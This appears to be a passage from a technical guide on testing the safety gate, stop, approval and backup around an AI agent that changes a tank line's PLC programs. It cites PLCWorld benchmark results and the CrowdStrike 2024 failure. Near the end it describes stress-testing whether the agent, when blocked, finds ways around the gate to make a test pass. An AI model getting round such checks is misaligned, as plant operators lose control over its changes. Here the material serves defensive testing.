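For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. A run of 300 trials without a failure supports a miss rate of at most about 1%. To support a rate below one in a thousand, the engineers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one violation gets through, they need about 4,700 trials to support the same bound.

Drills on physical equipment are too few to establish a low failure rate by themselves. A button that fails 22% of the time could still pass all twelve stop drills in a year. For a standard button, engineers can add failure data from thousands of identical ones, but a plant's own gate has no such history.

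The trials must also differ from each other and resemble the cases the gate will face. The 720 failed attacks on auto mode that Willison quoted would support a bound of about 0.4% if they were independent, but they came from 72 scenarios, which support a bound of only about 4%. For an exact rule such as "reject setpoints above 900 litres", repeating the same input 3,000 times adds nothing because the result never varies. Engineers learn more from a few well-chosen inputs or a proof.

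### Model checking

A model checker is a program that explores every state a model of the software can reach. It either confirms that a rule holds in all of them or produces a sequence of states that breaks the rule. On the tank line, it could prove that the program switches the pump off whenever the level reading is 900 litres or more. The proof would cover every combination of inputs in the model, which no number of trials could do. It would not show that the reading is correct, or that the controller is running the program the engineers checked.

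The number of states can also make the check too slow. Kim and colleagues adapted several published systems that write and check PLC programs. One of these, Agents4PLC, verified its rules on 11 of 100 tasks and ran out of time on 69, with a limit of two minutes for each round of checks. They later gave 63 timed-out models from another system five minutes each, and 61 timed out again.

A program can also satisfy every rule and still not work. One Agents4PLC program had to release a workpiece onto a receiver, where a sensor would confirm its arrival. The program waited for this confirmation before opening the gripper, so it waited forever. A language model had also written the rules, and they contained the same mistake about the sensor, so the program and its check had, in effect, a common-cause failure. The model checker let the sensor input take any value, so it could not detect that the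 signal would never arrive.

### Simulated plants

A simulated plant exposes this kind of mistake because the program's commands affect its later sensor readings. In Kim and colleagues' PLCWorld, the simulated equipment moves after each program cycle, and its new positions determine the next inputs. PLCWorld contains 100 tasks, half of which involve moving equipment and half handling materials. Each task has several operating conditions, such as a slower gripper or a different starting position, making 473 task-condition pairs in total. The conditions stay within ranges stated in the task description that the language model receives.

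PLCWorld scores task success and safety violations separately. A program succeeds if it achieves the required result by the deadline and in a permitted order. It commits a violation if it breaks a stated safety rule at any point, even if it recovers later. Six language models each wrote three programs per task without tools or feedback, for 1,419 cases per model.

| Model | Task success, all cases | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Safety violations, cases that ran |
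|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.7% | 84.0% | 24.5% | 16.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 61.2% | 97.5% | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.4% | 79.9% | 19.2% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49.2% | 81.1% | 3.1% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 38.3% | 74.5% | 1.2% | 27.1% |
| GPT-4o | 2.2% | 8.8% | 0% | 26.5% |

Easy tasks involve a single function, such as closing a gripper, while hard tasks involve independent jobs that share equipment or space. Hard tasks also have many more inputs and outputs, so the drop in success can't be attributed to sharing alone. The violation rates exclude programs that failed a basic format check, which left only 219 of GPT-4o's cases.

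In 242 of the 3,787 successful cases, the program broke a safety rule on the way to the correct result. An engineer who checked only whether the job was finished would have accepted all of them. A simulation of the tank line should therefore record the highest level during each fill as well as the final level.

The adapted systems with built-in checks did not do consistently better than GPT-5.5 on its own. They succeeded in 52.9% to 63.0% of cases, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5.5 in the matching run. The adapted version of Tu and colleagues' system passed its own checks on 89 tasks, but its programs for those tasks succeeded in 242 of 414 cases and broke a safety rule in 81. Kim and colleagues set their own limits on time and computing for these systems, so the original versions might do better.

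PLCWorld does not simulate contact forces or bending, and nobody has compared its simulated equipment with measurements from real machines. A simulated plant also contains only the hazards its designers thought of. For example, if the tank line's simulation has no foam, a program that can't handle foam will still pass the foam test.

### Fault injection

Engineers use fault injection to see how a system behaves when something breaks. They cause a fault on purpose, preferably on a test line, and compare the response with the correct one.

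| Injected fault | Correct response on the tank line |
|---|---|
| The level reading freezes at 400 litres during a fill | The PLC notices that the level isn't rising and stops the pump |
| The gate's process crashes | The deployment tool refuses to load anything |
| The network fails halfway through a release | The line keeps its old table and program |
| The server's clock jumps back a day | Approvals that had expired stay expired |
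| The backup disk fills up | The pipeline stops releases and keeps the existing copies |

A gate crash is especially worth testing because programmers often let the pipeline continue when a check doesn't respond, so the deployment tool may treat a missing response as approval. Fault injection shows how the system responds to these particular faults at the time of the test, but not how often they occur in practice or what happens in untested combinations.

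### Deliberately broken constraints

A gate that has never blocked anything may have received only good changes, or it may be unable to block bad ones. To find out, engineers can submit changes they know are wrong. Kim and colleagues used this method to check PLCWorld's scoring. They wrote 542 faulty programs, each designed to break one rule, and the scoring software detected the intended violation in every program under at least one operating condition. In 16 of the 739 runs, the violation did not occur because the operating conditions never triggered it. A faulty change can therefore appear harmless if engineers test it under only one condition.

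In a test for false blocks, PLCWorld accepted all 378 runs of 72 correct programs that solved the tasks differently from the reference solutions.

The engineers can check their tests in a similar way by breaking a copy of the tank line's gate. They delete the rule about the interlock's limit and rerun all the tests. If every test still passes, none of them was testing that rule. This takes little work for exact rules, since a script can delete them one at a time. It reveals missing tests for existing rules, but not missing rules.

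### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty data file that its own checking software had approved. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports that the file disrupted hospitals and airlines and, by Microsoft's estimate, affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total.

CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole computer. The company regularly sends it small files with patterns of suspicious behaviour. These are configuration data rather than code, like the tank line's setpoint table. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure through four steps:

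1. In February 2024, CrowdStrike introduced a new type of pattern. Its written definition had 21 fields, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20 values.
2. The tests used a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the program never had to read the missing value. The first files that CrowdStrike sent to customers also used wildcards there, and they worked.
3. On 19 July, a new file required a specific value in the last field. The checking software, the Content Validator, expected 21 values because the definition said so, and it approved the file.
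4. Falcon tried to read the missing value from beyond the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

The Content Validator compared the file with the definition, but the definition described the program incorrectly. All 12 fixed cases in the automated tests had a wildcard in the last field, and more cases like them would also have passed. The stress test, which was meant to reveal harmful interactions, also used a pattern that matched every possible value.

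The company reported six findings and changed several parts of the process:

- The build software now checks that the number of values matches the definition, and Falcon checks the length of its list before reading from it.
- Automated tests try a specific value in every field.
- The Content Validator accepts only a wildcard in the last field of these files, and CrowdStrike planned a more general check for 19 August.
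- Every new set of patterns goes through testing, where previously the company had relied on a test of the first one.
- New files go to a small group of computers first and reach more only after a period without problems. Customers can also choose when and where to install them.

Releasing in stages is the most general of these measures because it limits the damage from faults that nobody has thought to test for. CrowdStrike wrote this account itself less than three weeks after the failure, when the two outside firms it had hired to review the software had only just begun their work.

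The tank line's gate could make the same mistake if it checked the setpoint table against a description of the columns. Suppose the description lists a maximum pump speed in the last column, but the running program doesn't read that column. The gate would approve a slow fill, but the pump would run at full speed. To catch this, the pipeline has to load the table into the real program on a test controller and measure the resulting flow.

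### Stop drills and restore drills

A drill tests the equipment together with the people who use it. In a stop drill on the tank line, an operator presses the stop button while the tank is filling with water, and a colleague measures how long the valve takes to close. They then check that the agent can no longer load anything, that releasing the button starts nothing, and that old jobs have left the queue. Some drills should be unannounced, because an operator who expects one will respond faster than usual.

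A stop that works during an idle moment may still fail in the middle of a release, so staff should repeat the drill at each step. Drills can't cover every possible moment, but real stops provide further evidence if the system records them. Lundteigen notes that plants collect data on when their protective functions activate, how quickly the valves respond and what position they reach.

In a restore drill, staff rebuild the system from a backup. The pipeline's automatic trial restore shows that the files are usable, but it relies on the pipeline's own credentials and tools, which an attack or outage may take away. In a useful drill, the people on duty therefore have only what they would have in an emergency, and they time the whole recovery. A successful drill doesn't guarantee the next recovery, because the next backup may be damaged and the people on the next shift may not know where to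 find the password.

Drills and proof tests can leave a protection disabled, as happened at Buncefield because of the missing padlock. Control Global's *How to develop SIF proof tests* therefore makes returning the system to service part of the test procedure. It also includes comparing the results with earlier ones. For example, a valve that closes in 4.1 seconds one year and 4.8 the next passes a five-second limit both times but may fail the following year.

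### A test plan for the tank pipeline

To test the gate, the stop, the approval point and the backup, the engineers could use a copy of the pipeline and a spare controller for everything except the water fills. The gate in this example also has a classifier that decides whether a file is too confidential to leave the plant.

| Part | Test | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Gate: exact rules | Submit values just below, at and just above each limit, then missing values, text instead of numbers and wrong units. Delete each rule in turn and repeat the tests. | The gate blocks every forbidden or unreadable value and passes every permitted one. Each deletion makes at least one test fail. |
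| Gate: classifier | Submit 300 different confidential files and 300 harmless ones, none of which the developers used to adjust the classifier. | No misses and at most 15 false blocks. |
| Stop | Press the button during a water fill. Separately, halt the pipeline after each step of a release. | The valve shuts within six seconds, the agent can load nothing, and a reset starts nothing. The line holds one complete, approved version. |
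| Approval point | Edit a program after its approval, reuse an old approval, leave a request unanswered and switch off the approval service. | The deployment tool loads nothing in any of the four cases. |
| Backup | Two people restore the latest copy without the agent, the pipeline or the usual login system. | Every value matches, a simulated fill stops at its setpoint, and the work takes less than an hour. |

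The classifier's 300 trials without a miss support a miss rate of at most about 1% for files like those in the test. If it misses one, the engineers need a new set of files to retest it after correcting the fault, because they will have adjusted the classifier to the old set. They could decide in advance to accept one miss, but would then need about 475 confidential files to support the same limit.

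The approval tests cover only the software. The plant separately measures what share of deliberately inserted errors the engineer catches. This plan sets no pass mark for her catch rate, but the plant uses it to decide how far to rely on her.

The parts also need to be tested together, because an agent may respond to a block by trying something else. The engineers give the agent a task that is easier to complete by breaking a rule, such as making a foam test pass when the interlock keeps tripping. They run 50 variations in simulation and examine the final files and the highest level reached in each run. If no run enters a forbidden state, the true rate of forbidden states for such tasks is probably below 6%. This is weak evidence of reliability, but the test may reveal ways around the gate that nobody included in the list of faulty changes.

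Each part has a regular test date and a list of events that require an earlier test:

| Part | Regular test | Test again after |
|---|---|---|
| Gate: exact rules | Monthly | Any change to the rules, the file format or the program that reads the files |
| Gate: classifier | Every three months | A new model version, new instructions, a new kind of file or a customer contract that changes what is confidential |
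| Stop | Monthly | Any change to the PLC, the valve, the release steps or the agent's credentials |
| Approval point | Monthly | Any change to the deployment tool, the login system or the list of approvers |
| Backup | Every three months | Any change to the storage, the controller or the people on call |
| All parts together | Every three months | A new agent model, a new tool or any real incident |

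These tests supplement the automatic trial restore before every load. The pipeline should also record the exact version of each language model and stop using that model if the version changes, since a provider may update it without the plant requesting it. Lundteigen describes a similar practice for physical safety systems. Before changing a setpoint, a controller's software or even a test interval, the plant assesses whether the change could compromise safety, and it may have to return to the hazard analysis.

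When a test fails, the engineers stop all releases that depend on the failed part. They must also check what was released since the last successful test, because the fault may have begun just after it. For example, if a monthly test shows that the gate no longer checks the interlock's limit, and the pipeline has released 40 changes since the previous test, the engineers run all 40 through the repaired gate and compare the limit on the running controller with the signed one. They then add the failed case to the permanent tests and test the part more often until it has passed several times in a row.
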